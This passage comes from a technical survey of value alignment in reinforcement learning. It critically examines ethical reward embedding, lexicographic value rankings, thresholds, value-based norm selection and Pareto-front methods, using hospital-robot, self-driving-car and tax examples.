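| Efficient agents | Weight | All survive, without ethical rewards | All survive, with ethical rewards |
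|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.5 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 1.72 | 66% | 98% |

Each game required seven training runs. The search assumes that all weights below some limit fail and all weights above it work. But it tests each weight in only one run, and agents could settle on a different equilibrium in another.

Weights of 5 and above reduced the agents' individual returns and hardly improved their ethical ones. Raising the weight above the necessary minimum does not change the optimal policies, so the loss must come from imperfect learning. A weight well above the minimum, which helps an agent that learns with a table, can therefore lower the individual returns of one that learns with a neural network.

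The test for an acceptable weight is also much looser than the original definition of an ethical policy. In the game with four efficient agents, the reference policy has a total ethical return of about 29, so agents can fall short by nearly 14% and still pass. Because the test adds up the returns of all agents, one agent's praiseworthy actions can offset another's violations. The test also doesn't measure how the agents that need help fare. Under the policy the new agents learned, the total ethical return was slightly higher than under the reference policy, but the individual return of the game's one inefficient agent was −18.1 rather than −7.9, probably because it spent longer below the survival threshold.

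## Combining ranked values

The hospital robot should let patients sleep, avoid running into them and treat them fairly, but these aims can conflict. Ethical embedding as described so far handles one moral value at a time. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extends it to several values by having the designer rank them.

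Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues start from a value system ⟨V, ⪰⟩, where V is a set of moral values and ⪰ is a total order that places every value above or below every other. This is restrictive because it rules out ties. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues mention that bioethicists regard autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice as equally important in principle, and put some before others only in particular contexts. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025) use no ranking and let an organisation's decision-makers choose from the Pareto set.

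### The agent's goal as one of the values

The single-value embedding kept the agent's own goal separate from ethics. Here the goal is part of the value system, represented by achievement, one of Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values. Because the end does not justify the means, achievement cannot rank first, but the formal definition requires only that at least one value rank above it. For example, the designer of a self-driving car could rank safety first, reaching the destination (achievement) second and the passengers' comfort third.

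Each value has a single reward function, which is positive for praiseworthy actions, negative for blameworthy ones and zero for neutral ones. Norms no longer appear separately, so the designer has to express an obligation by giving a negative reward to every alternative to the obligatory action. The reward also does not distinguish a prohibited action from a permitted offence.

The simpler reward also has advantages. Negative scores now count, which can remove the incentive to keep emptying and refilling a bin. An ethical policy is now the best policy by the ranking, and a finite model always has one. Even the survey chatbot, which could not avoid every penalty, would therefore have an ethical policy.

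Within one value, however, praise can still outweigh wrongdoing, so the street-cleaning robot would enter the private garden. Treating norms and praise as separate values, with norms ranked first, would keep the robot out, but the 2023 paper does not do this.

### Lexicographic ordering

Lexicographic ordering compares two policies by their expected returns for the top-ranked value. If these are equal, it compares their expected returns for the second value, and so on, just as alphabetical order uses the second letters of two words only when the first letters are the same.

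Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has one state, four actions and three values. The third value ranks highest, then the first, then the second. The last two columns of the table show the weighted sums of the rewards for two sets of weights.

| Action | Rewards for values 1, 2, 3 | Place in the ranking | Sum with weights (3, 1, 4) | Sum with weights (1, 1, 0.25) |
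|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 5, 4, −1 | fourth | 15 | 8.75 |
| a₂ | 1, −2, 8 | second | 33 | 1 |
| a₃ | 4, 3, 8 | first | 47 | 9 |
| a₄ | 5, 3, 2 | third | 26 | 8.5 |

Actions a₂ and a₃ tie on the third value with 8 points each. The first value breaks the tie in favour of a₃, by 4 to 1. The paper's proposed weights, (3, 1, 4), also select a₃ and put all four actions in the right order.

The weights in the last column also select a₃, although they give the highest-ranked value the least weight. The embedding only requires the best policy to score highest, and here a₃ does well on every value. Weights can therefore produce the same choice as a ranking without putting the values in the same order.

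### Why suitable weights exist

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that for any finite multi-objective Markov decision process and any ranking, there are positive weights that make the ethical policy optimal.

The proof for two values is the same as for the single-value embedding, except that the top value replaces ethics and the lower value replaces the agent's own goal. A large enough weight on the top value rules out every policy that falls short on it, and the lower value determines the choice among the rest.

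For more than two values, the proof uses induction. The induction hypothesis is that suitable weights exist for all the values except the top one. Those weights combine the rewards for these values into a single reward. The two-value case then applies to this combined reward and the reward for the top value.

This step has a gap. Weights that select the right policy when the top value is set aside may select the wrong one among the policies that are best for the top value. Suppose a₂ in the example is changed to (1, 20, 8). Without the third value, which is the top one, a₁ ranks first, and weights of 5 and 1 for the first two values select it with a sum of 29. But a₁ does badly on the third value, which leaves a₂ and a₃. The same weights give a₂ a sum of 25 and a₃ a sum of 23, although a₃ ranks higher. The proof can be repaired by first discarding the policies that are not best for the top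 value, then choosing weights for the lower values. Here the first weight must exceed 17/3, or about 5.7, and the weights (6, 1, 2) select a₃. The theorem is therefore correct, but the published induction does not quite prove it.

### Small gaps need large weights

The theorem depends on finiteness because the required weight grows as the gap in the top value shrinks. If a₂ in the original example scored slightly more than 8 on the third value, it would become the best action by the ranking, however much worse it was on the other two. With weights of 3 and 1 for the first two values, a₃ is ahead of a₂ by 3 × 3 + 5 = 14 on those values. The weight of the third value has to make up for this:

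| Reward of a₂ for the third value | Gap between a₂ and a₃ | Weight needed for the third value |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | above 14 |
| 8.1 | 0.1 | above 140 |
| 8.01 | 0.01 | above 1,400 |

A finite model has a smallest gap, so some weight is large enough to preserve the ranking. When gaps can be arbitrarily small, there may be no such weight, as with the robot that could pass a sleeping patient at any speed.

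Adding more values makes the problem worse, because each weight must outweigh all the lower ones combined. If returns for each value span 10 points and never differ by less than 0.1, the second-lowest value may need 100 times the weight of the lowest, and the next one 10,100 times. With seven values, the top weight could reach about a trillion. The lowest values would then have little effect on an agent that estimates returns from experience, because small errors in its estimate for the top value would outweigh them. These are worst cases, and the weights can be far smaller if the best policy does well on several values at once.

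### Computing the weights

The algorithm first computes the part of the convex hull that contains the policies that are best for some set of positive weights. It sorts these policies by the ranking and takes the first, π*, as the ethical policy. Then it finds the weights with a linear program, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum under linear conditions. If V(π) is the list of expected returns of the policy π, and w the list of weights, the program is:

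minimise w · V(π*)

subject to

- w · V(π*) ≥ w · V(π) + ε for every other policy π on this part of the hull
- wᵢ > 0 for every value
- wₐ = 1 for achievement

The first condition requires π* to be better than every alternative by at least a small margin ε. The last leaves the individual reward unchanged. If the agent can start in several states, the first condition must hold for each, and the program minimises the average over the starting states.

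Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues minimise the ethical policy's combined return because they assume that the designer must give something up to reward the agent. They describe the result as the smallest possible weights, but minimising the return does not always minimise the weights. If the ethical policy has a return of 0 for some value, that value's weight does not affect the combined return, so the program does nothing to keep the weight small. If the best possible return for the top value is negative, increasing its weight lowers the combined return and never violates the first condition, so the program has no minimum and the weight can grow without limit. Minimising the sum of the weights would avoid both problems.

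### The self-driving car

The first test used a car on a small grid with two pedestrians and some bumpy areas. At each step, the car moves 0, 1 or 2 cells up, left or right. The pedestrians walk anticlockwise and decide at random which crosswalk to use, and in one cell they sometimes stop. The car receives 14 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step, and it loses 10 whenever it hits a pedestrian or a bump. Safety ranks first, then comfort, then achievement.

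The relevant part of the hull has 14 policies. The table compares the ethical one with the policy that is best for achievement alone.

| | Achievement | Second return | Third return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical policy | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement only | 10 | −20 | −7.5 |
| Weight | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

With these weights, the ethical policy has a combined return of 6, and the other policy has −9.1. A Q-learning agent learned the ethical policy, which avoids all collisions and bumps but takes four more steps.

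The paper is inconsistent about which return represents safety. It first lists the returns in the order achievement, comfort, safety. But it then assigns the second reward to hitting pedestrians, and treats −20 as the safety return when discussing the results. The first order is more plausible. The bumps do not move, so a car that always takes the same route hits the same number of them on every trip, and −20 is consistent with hitting two. Only the pedestrians behave randomly, so an average such as −7.5 probably comes from them.

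If so, the weights reverse the ranking, with 0.55 for safety, 0.75 for comfort and 1 for achievement. On the other reading, safety has 0.75 and comfort 0.55, but achievement, which ranks last, still has the largest weight. Either way, the weights do not measure how important the values are. The linear program did not minimise the weights either. The ethical policy's combined return is 6 + 0 + 0 whatever the weights for safety and comfort are, so 75 and 55 would have been as good a solution as 0.75 and 0.55.

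This differs from the usual reading of a weight as the importance of its objective, which Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024) use in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*. Their example is a passenger with back pain and little money who is in no hurry, and who gives speed a weight of 0.1, saving money 0.5 and comfort 0.4. With these weights, braking before a speed bump scores 1 and accelerating scores 0. But the weights express importance only if the rewards have comparable scales. If the designer measured speed in units a tenth the size, the rewards for speed would be ten times as large, and accelerating would score 4.5 and braking 0.64.

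Weights computed for one environment may also fail to preserve the ranking in another. If safety has a weight of 0.55, hitting a pedestrian reduces the car's reward by 5.5 points, so the car would hit one if that saved six steps. It would also accept up to an 18% risk of hitting one to save a single step. The ranking forbids both, but the car learns only from the weighted reward.

A follow-up shows that an agent can violate its top-ranked value more often than its second. Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, trained an agent to put pedestrians' safety before that of its passengers and before reaching the goal. In 1,000 random scenarios, it never hit an obstacle, but it hit an average of 0.077 pedestrians per trip. Some collisions may have been unavoidable, or the agent may not have fully learned the optimal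 policy.

Veronese and colleagues also extracted three readable rules from the agent's behaviour. One lets the car drive fast towards a goal more than one cell away if a pedestrian in that direction is more than two cells away. A second agent that followed the rules hit 0.07 pedestrians per trip, about as many as the first, and arrived sooner, but it hit 0.33 obstacles per trip. The rules preserved most of what the first agent had learned about avoiding pedestrians, the top value, but lost much of what it had learned about avoiding obstacles, the second.

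### The cost of more values

To measure how the cost grows with the number of values, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used WalkRoom, an artificial grid with one dimension for each value. Moving along a dimension incurs a penalty for the corresponding value, so the ethical policy is to reach a goal with as little movement as possible along the most important dimensions. They tried 2 to 9 values and 2 to 9 cells per dimension, with ten runs for each combination. With seven cells per dimension, the average times were:

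| Values | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Each additional value multiplies the number of states by seven, but it multiplies the running time by about 8, then 14, then 25. The running time grows faster because the algorithm also has to track more policies in each state. Half of the 64 combinations took at most 10 seconds, and 13 took more than 10 hours. An agent that had to respect all ten of Schwartz's values could use this method only in a very small world.

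Computing the hull takes nearly all the time. In the largest case in the table, sorting the policies and solving the linear program together took less than a fiftieth of a second. The hull contains the best policy for every possible ranking, so a designer can quickly try different rankings and see what they lead to without recomputing it. The car has four permissible rankings, because achievement may not come first. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the car's behaviour changes with the ranking.

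In *Safety embedding*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) try to avoid computing the hull. They propose a deep-learning method that needs less computation, for the case of two objectives, a task and safety, where safety always comes first.

### Is strict priority reasonable?

Under a lexicographic ordering, the slightest gain in the top value outweighs any loss in the values below it. This does no harm in the car experiment, because the car can avoid pedestrians completely and still arrive. Several policies have a perfect safety return, so the choice between them can depend on comfort and achievement. On a real road, every trip carries some risk, so a car that stays parked has a slightly better safety return than one that drives with extreme care. The ranking therefore favours staying parked, regardless of comfort and achievement.

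More values make such paralysis more likely. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) argues that a system with dozens of objectives and a strict rule for combining them would usually do nothing, because almost every action is bad for at least one objective.

The 2023 paper defends strict priority on ethical grounds with the maxim about ends and means. The maxim supports ranking the agent's own goal below the prevention of harm, but it does not explain why one moral value should always take priority over another. For example, it does not imply that a tiny gain in safety justifies a great injustice. Even for the agent's own goal, the maxim rules out certain means of achieving it, whereas a strict ranking also requires the agent to give up the goal for a negligible reduction in risk.

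Ranking safety first has a better, practical defence. Any fixed exchange rate between safety and speed implies that some amount of saved time is worth a collision, and designers may be unwilling to name that amount. *Lexicographic multiobjective reinforcement learning* (2022) adds that designers do not always know how safe an agent can be in a given environment. With ranking they do not need to know, because the agent becomes as safe as it can and then pursues its task. The approach is still used where violations would be very serious. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks safety above reward for agents that control physical systems and learn only from stored data, because violations during training would be unacceptable.

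Designers can also soften a strict ranking by changing how actions are scored. If the car loses safety points only for entering a crosswalk when a pedestrian is within two cells, careful driving gets a perfect score of 0 despite the remaining risk, and lower-ranked values can then determine how the car drives. This requires someone to judge which risks are small enough to ignore.

### Thresholds

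Thresholded lexicographic ordering counts the top-ranked value only up to an explicit threshold. All policies that reach the threshold tie on that value, and the next value decides between them. If no policy reaches it, the one that comes closest is chosen.

In the hospital robot example, entering the ward has a return of 13 for delivery and −1 for quiet, trying the side door has 11.1 and −0.525, and waiting for ever has −3.3 and 0. If quiet ranks strictly first, the robot waits for ever. With a threshold of −0.6 for quiet, the side door and waiting are both acceptable, and the robot tries the side door because its delivery return is higher. With a threshold of −0.5, the side door falls just below the threshold, so the robot waits for ever and never delivers anything.

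A threshold also gives the agent an allowance and an incentive to use it up. A robot that enters the ward directly on 15% of days, chosen at random, and tries the side door on the others has a quiet return of about −0.596. This still meets the threshold of −0.6 and raises the delivery return from 11.1 to 11.4. The patients sleep worse, but this does not count against the robot's policy in the ordering because the threshold is still met.

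Smith and colleagues give three reasons to avoid fixed thresholds. Designers may not be able to choose a suitable one in advance. A priority that fades gradually may fit their aims better than one that is absolute up to some level and then disappears. And a gradual trade-off may be closer to how people weigh gains and losses. They propose several smooth functions instead. The most successful one transforms each return x as follows and then adds up the results:

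f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) if x ≤ 0

The function gives less weight to each further unit of gain and more weight to each further unit of loss. In tests on four small grid worlds, an agent using it learned faster than one using a threshold. For the hospital robot's returns, the function gives 0.92 for the ward, 1.80 for the side door and −27 for waiting, so the robot tries the side door. But if the penalty for waking the patients were 10 instead of 1, the side door's score would drop to −187 and the robot would wait forever. The designer no longer has to choose a threshold, but the scale of the rewards now matters just as much.

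Thresholds and smooth functions can select compromises that no linear weights can reach, such as a side door with a delivery return of only 4, but the designer loses the convenience of a single weighted reward. Deschamps and colleagues explain that the best policy under a non-linear function may have to act at random or take past events into account. In their example, a delivery truck serves two clients, and its score is the number of deliveries to the client who receives fewer. If the truck always does the same thing in the same state, it serves only one client and scores 0. To do better, it has to keep track of which client it has served less.

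## Choosing norms when values conflict

Values that are each consistent on their own can still conflict. For example, a patient has fallen in a ward at night, and a hospital robot is outside the door. The value of care obliges the robot to go in and help, but the value of rest prohibits it from entering while patients are asleep. The robot will break a norm whatever it does, so the soundness theorem does not apply, because it requires a policy that breaks no norm.

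### Adding up the penalties

Suppose the designer derives an ethical reward from each value and adds the two. In the 2022 version, each breach subtracts 1 from the reward. Going in breaches one norm for rest and staying out for one step breaches one norm for care, so the two options tie. Now suppose rest includes a second norm, against switching on the lights at night, and the robot needs light to help. Going in then subtracts 2, so the robot stays out. If the designer had covered entering and lighting with a single norm against disturbing patients, the tie would have remained, so the outcome depends on how finely the designer divides each value into norms.

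The formalism penalises the robot again for every step in which it neglects its obligation. With γ = 0.7, the total penalty for staying out is 1.7 if a nurse arrives after two steps and 2.19 if she arrives after three, so the robot goes in only in the second case. The extra weight given to a longer wait is a side effect of how the formalism penalises obligations, though it may seem sensible. If the norm for rest were an obligation to keep quiet and the norm for care were a prohibition on abandoning a patient, the repeated penalties could apply to going in instead.

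The 2020 version lets the designer give each norm its own penalty, for example 10 for neglecting a fallen patient and 2 for waking the others. These penalties can resolve the conflict sensibly, but only if the designer chose them with both values in mind. A person would consider whether the patient is injured, whether the others can go back to sleep, and whether a nurse is already on her way. The sum of the penalties reflects such considerations only where the designer has written them into a precondition or a penalty. Lexicographic weights can enforce a strict ranking of the values, which makes the number of norms irrelevant. But a strict ranking gives the same answer whether care requires lifting someone off the floor or picking up a newspaper.

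### From scores to norms

Serramia and colleagues use values to decide which norms to enact, so that contradictory norms never apply together, instead of enforcing every norm and leaving penalties to settle the conflicts. Their method is for a policymaker who has a list of candidate norms and a ranking of values.

Each value gives every action two scores between −1 and 1. The first, α⁺, measures how good it is to perform the action, and the second, α⁻, measures how good it is to skip it. The two scores cannot have the same sign, so an action cannot be good both to perform and to skip. The action-evaluation function E includes only α⁺.

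A norm promotion function then calculates how far a norm about the action promotes the value:

- obligation: (α⁺ − α⁻) / 2
- permission: k (α⁺ − α⁻) / 2
- prohibition: −(α⁺ − α⁻) / 2

The policymaker chooses k, a number from 0 to 1. In the ward, suppose that going in scores 0.9 for care and −0.6 for rest, while staying out scores −0.9 for care and 0.2 for rest. An obligation to go in then promotes care by 0.9 and demotes rest by 0.4, while a prohibition on going in demotes care by 0.9 and promotes rest by 0.4.

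Serramia and colleagues combine the values by turning their ranking into weights. The lowest-ranked value gets a weight of 1, and every other value gets 1 plus the sum of the weights below it, so the weights are 1, 2, 4 and so on if there are no ties. A norm's total is the sum of its promotion of each value times that value's weight. If care ranks first, the obligation to go in has a total of 2 × 0.9 − 0.4 = 1.4. If rest ranks first, the total is still positive, at 0.9 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.1. Unlike a strict ranking, this method lets a lower-ranked value prevail when the norm affects it much more strongly.

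The last step is to choose a set of norms. An optimiser gives each candidate a 1 (enact) or a 0 (do not enact) and looks for the highest combined total. It may not enact two norms that are incompatible, or two of which one already covers the other. Serramia and colleagues illustrate this with the public civility game, with civility ranked above timeliness and k set to 1:

| Candidate norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total |
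|---|---|---|---|
| Oblige agents to clean up garbage in front of them | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Oblige agents to clean up all garbage they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Permit agents to kick garbage out of the way | −1 | 1 | −1 |

No two of these norms may apply together, so the optimiser selects the first. A prohibition of kicking would have had a total of 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, more than any norm in the table, but the optimiser cannot select it because nobody proposed it.

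The promotion function also never scores a permission above both an obligation and a prohibition for the same action. The permission's total is always k times the obligation's, and the prohibition's total is the obligation's with the sign reversed. If all three are candidates, the optimiser therefore obliges actions that are good on balance and prohibits those that are bad on balance. This contradicts Serramia and colleagues' starting principle that obligation suits only actions that are also bad to skip. Binning a stranger's garbage, valued at 0.8 for performing and 0 for skipping, should be permitted rather than obligatory, but obligation scores 0.4 and permission only 0.4k.

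### Norms for three countries

Serramia and colleagues apply the method to the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey. They ask whether a country should permit or prohibit justified divorce and adoption by homosexual couples, given two values, religion and permissiveness.

The weight of religion is the share of respondents who call religion important in their lives, and the weight of permissiveness is the remaining share. Serramia and colleagues base the action scores on two other questions, which ask whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples and how far divorce can be justified. They convert the answers to a scale from −1 to 1. The average among religious respondents is religion's score for the action, and the average among the others is permissiveness's score. Skipping an action gets the same score with the opposite sign.

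| | Sweden | Albania | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of religion | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Weight of permissiveness | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Adoption, score by religion | 0.44 | −0.64 | −0.09 |
| Adoption, score by permissiveness | 0.61 | −0.58 | 0.12 |
| Divorce, score by religion | 0.56 | −0.33 | 0.01 |
| Divorce, score by permissiveness | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| Total for permitting adoption | 0.56 | −0.62 | 0.07 |
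| Total for permitting divorce | 0.70 | −0.29 | 0.25 |

The method recommends permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. Serramia and colleagues conclude that the choice of norms is sensitive to the value system. However, the two values support different recommendations in only one of the six cases, Czech adoption, where religion would need a weight above 0.57 to reverse the result.

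The values also affect the recommendations less than they seem to. Each score is a group's average answer, and each weight is that group's share of the respondents, so the weighted sum is the average answer of all respondents, apart from those who skipped a question. Averaging the survey answers directly, without considering religion or permissiveness, would give the same recommendations.

Turning an average into a norm also exaggerates it. The Albanian total for divorce corresponds to an average answer of about 4.2 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). People who give such an answer presumably think divorce is sometimes justified, but the method recommends prohibiting it even when it is justified, because it turns every total below zero into a prohibition.

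Serramia and colleagues leave obligations out of the candidate norms because they do not seem reasonable here. If they were included, an obligation to divorce in justified cases would have the same total in Sweden as a permission when k = 1, and the optimiser would select the obligation over the permission for any smaller k. The policymaker's common sense in drawing up the list prevents this absurd result.

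### Many minor norms against one important norm

The same researchers had already criticised this kind of sum in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020). Their example is a country that has to choose rules for its airport borders and ranks free movement above safety. One candidate norm lets everyone cross freely. Three others require travellers to show a passport, pass a security check and fill in a customs form. The group's 2018 method gives free movement a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1, so free crossing scores 2 and the three safety norms together score 3. The method therefore selects the safety norms, although the country prefers free movement.

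The 2023 method gives two ranked values the same weights. It would repeat the result if each norm fully promoted its own value and did not affect the other, but it can avoid this if the policymaker also records how far the safety norms demote free movement. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar trace the problem to addition itself, because enough "mediocre" norms, which do little for the most important values, can outweigh one norm that does a lot for them.

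Their alternative uses no promotion scores. The policymaker states only which values each norm promotes. The method ranks the norms by these values and compares two sets by how many top-ranked norms each contains, then by how many second-ranked norms, and so on. An optimiser can find the best set without listing every set by using weights that reproduce this order. The airport has six candidate norms for safety, counting variants, each with a weight of 1. Free crossing gets a weight of 7, so it outweighs all six together.

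This respects the ranking, but a norm that barely helps free movement would now outweigh any number of norms that greatly improve safety. The number of norms also still matters when values rank equally. If the country valued free movement and safety equally, the method would choose the three safety norms over the one free-movement norm because there are more of them.

### Scoring the paths that a norm allows

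In all these methods, someone has to say in advance how good an action is or which values a norm promotes. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, instead judge norms by their consequences. They represent a value as a preference between states, using a number from −1 to 1 for how much better or worse one state is than another by that value. For example, someone who values gender equality prefers a state with equal pay.

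A norm changes which states follow from which actions. A 20% income tax, for example, changes what a worker has after payday. To measure a norm's alignment with a value, Sierra and colleagues take all the paths (sequences of steps from state to state) that are possible once the norm is in force. The alignment is the average preference over every step of every path. If there are too many paths to list, they take a random sample.

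They test the idea on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each receive 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a player who defects alone receives 9 and the other nothing. One norm is a tax of a third on all gains. Another is a tax that takes nothing from gains of 0 or 3, but 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. For a player who strictly prefers equality, the second tax is the best aligned unless both players choose their moves at random. The first scores no better than having no tax, because it leaves the ratio between the players' gains unchanged. But the second tax leaves two cooperating players with 3 each instead of 6, the same as if they had both defected, and the equality score doesn't reflect that loss.

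In this example, the preference for a step is the inequality before it minus the inequality after it. When these preferences are summed along a path, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do for the potentials of Ng and colleagues, so the total depends only on the first and last states. One advantage is that a robot earns nothing by emptying and refilling a bin. However, a period of extreme inequality also does not affect the total if the path ends in equality.

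Averages can also hide a violation that lowers the score of its own step. Suppose a norm lets the hospital robot drive at normal speed, and only two paths are possible, each with five steps. On the first, nobody is in the way, and every step scores 0.4 for the patients' wellbeing because the medicine is arriving quickly. On the second, four steps score 0.4, but one scores −1, the minimum, because the robot runs into a patient. A stricter norm makes the robot stop whenever a patient is near, and every step on both of its paths scores 0.2.

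| Norm | First path | Second path | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 5 × 0.4 = 2 | 4 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.6 | 2.6 / 10 = 0.26 |
| Stop near patients | 5 × 0.2 = 1 | 5 × 0.2 = 1 | 2 / 10 = 0.2 |

The norm that allows the collision has the higher alignment. If the robot took another five ordinary steps after the collision, the average would rise to 0.31. The designer cannot correct this by giving the collision a worse score, because the scale ends at −1.

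Sierra and colleagues call their formula an initial proposal and suggest giving less weight to improbable paths. This would be more realistic, since the current formula gives a collision that happens once in a million trips the same weight as an ordinary delivery. But rare, grave violations would then affect the average even less.

Sierra and colleagues leave open how to combine several values. They mention the plain average as a trivial function that works well, and *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) adopts it. Under this average, a norm that scores −1 for safety and 1 for promptness gets 0 overall, the same as a norm that affects neither. Sierra and colleagues note that judging values by their consequences ultimately requires treating them as commensurable (measurable on a common scale), but does not require any particular way of combining them. If different people's preferences also have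 to be combined, the result can depend on whether values or people are combined first.

### Postponing the trade-off

A designer can avoid choosing in advance how to combine the values by discarding only options that are worse by any reasonable standard. One option dominates another if it is at least as good for every value and better for at least one. Options that no other option dominates are Pareto-optimal, and their scores form the Pareto front. The hospital robot's three policies for delivery and quiet are all Pareto-optimal.

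In 2025, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used this idea to connect the model of Sierra and colleagues with multi-objective reinforcement learning. They replace the set of norms with a protocol, which gives each action in each state a number from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (obligatory). Actions with numbers in between are permitted. The number is also the probability that an agent following the protocol will take the action, so a protocol has the same mathematical form as a policy.

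They prove that a protocol is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is a Pareto-optimal policy of the corresponding multi-objective Markov decision process. They treat each step's score for a value as the reward for that value, so a protocol's alignment with the value is its expected return multiplied by 1 − γ. Because this factor is the same for every protocol, alignment and expected return rank the protocols identically for each value, and the same protocols are Pareto-optimal under both. The proof requires that the next state depend only on the current state and action.

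The result holds for a new definition of alignment, which weights paths by their probability and discounts later steps, but not for the 2021 definition, which takes a plain average. The paper's example of a firefighter at a burning building with four people inside shows how much this matters. The two values are professionalism, which favours following the fire department's rules, and proximity, which favours responding to the community's urgent needs. Under one protocol, the firefighter assesses the situation, then puts out the fire in three steps, and only then brings out the four people one by one.

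| Step | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and plan | 1 | −0.5 |
| Contain the fire (three times) | 0.8 each | 0.2 each |
| Evacuate one person (four times) | 0.9 each | 1 each |
| Alignment with γ = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Plain average | 0.88 | 0.51 |

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report the discounted figures. The plain average of the same eight steps is much higher for proximity because it doesn't account for how long the people have to wait. Discounting is better in an emergency.

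The algorithm found 50 Pareto-optimal protocols for this situation. The fire department's decision-makers choose among them, seeing only the alignment scores. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suppose that the decision-makers choose the protocol with the highest proximity, which scores 0.48 for professionalism and 0.74 for proximity. Because the algorithm has stored only scores, it must then work out which actions produce them. In each state, it looks for an action whose immediate scores, plus the discounted scores of what can follow, add up to the chosen scores. In the starting state, only evacuating someone immediately meets this condition.

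Under the simulation's rules, this first action injures the firefighter, who enters a moderate fire with poor visibility and without the right equipment. Neither value penalises the injury unless it incapacitates the firefighter, so decision-makers who look only at the two scores would not learn about it. A Pareto front shows trade-offs only between the values included, and the firefighter's own health is not one of them.

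### Searching for tax rates

An exact Pareto front is feasible in a world with 400 states and five actions, but norms that contain adjustable numbers, such as tax rates, require a different kind of search. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) use a computer to adjust such numbers in a simulated society until the outcomes fit a value as well as possible. They search for the best norms for one value at a time, then calculate how well those norms serve the other values. They criticise earlier work by Serramia and colleagues for taking a norm's support for a value as given instead of measuring it by the norm's effects.

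Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, adapt this society and search for norms that promote several values at once. Their version has 200 citizens in five wealth groups. The norms set a tax rate for each group, each group's share of the redistributed money, the chance of catching tax evaders, and the fine. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random settings for these norms, simulates the society under each, and favours those that no other setting dominates. It then combines and slightly alters these to produce new settings, and repeats the process for 500 generations.

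The five values belong to different parties. The government wants equality, which reaches its maximum of 1 when everyone has the same wealth. The richest group wants the largest possible share of all wealth, and the poorest group wants a low tax rate for itself. The table shows the best settings found for each of these three values.

| Best setting for | Equality | Richest group's share of wealth | Poorest group's tax rate |
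|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.9996 | 20% | 1.3% |
| Wealth of the richest group | −0.60 | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| Low tax for the poorest group | −0.23 | 65% | 0% |

All three come from the undominated settings found by the search. The second takes almost everything from the poorest citizens, but it is undominated because no other setting gives the richest group more. An option that is best for even one value is hard to dominate, however badly it scores on the others. Pareto optimality is therefore a weak reason to choose an option, and a party can keep extreme options in the undominated set by having its self-interest counted as a value.

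The third row shows a different problem. Its tax rate of zero for the poorest group leaves the richest fifth of the citizens with two thirds of the wealth, although such a rate sounds as if it should help the poorest. The search optimises the formula, and someone has to judge whether the formula captures the value. Fairness, another of the five values, is defined oddly, as evaders ending up in the poorest group. Its reported scores go up to 7, although the formula allows at most 1.

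Riad and colleagues leave the final choice to decision-makers, who must still set priorities among the values but can compare actual alternatives when they do. It is easier to decide whether a little more equality is worth a slightly higher tax than to state in general how much equality matters. But someone must first choose the values, write their formulas and decide which norms the computer may adjust, and these decisions determine which alternatives the decision-makers see.

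### Four rules, one table

Suppose the hospital has to choose among four sets of norms for deliveries at night. The robot could switch on the ward's lights, use a fast lane, or move at walking pace along either a marked or an unmarked route. The scores are invented.

| Norm set | Safety | Rest | Promptness | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights on | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
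| Fast lane | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Walking pace, marked route | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Walking pace, unmarked route | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Adding up the scores selects the fast lane. A strict ranking with safety first selects the lights. The maximin rule, which chooses the option whose lowest score is highest, selects walking pace but leaves the two routes tied. The Pareto rule rejects only the unmarked route, which the marked one dominates, and keeps the other three options.

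Adding the scores treats a point of safety as worth as much as a point of promptness, so the choice depends on the units, as it does with weighted rewards. If the promptness scores were halved, the marked route would have the higher sum, 0.4 to 0.35. The choice does not depend on where each scale has its zero, since raising every score for rest by the same amount raises every sum equally.

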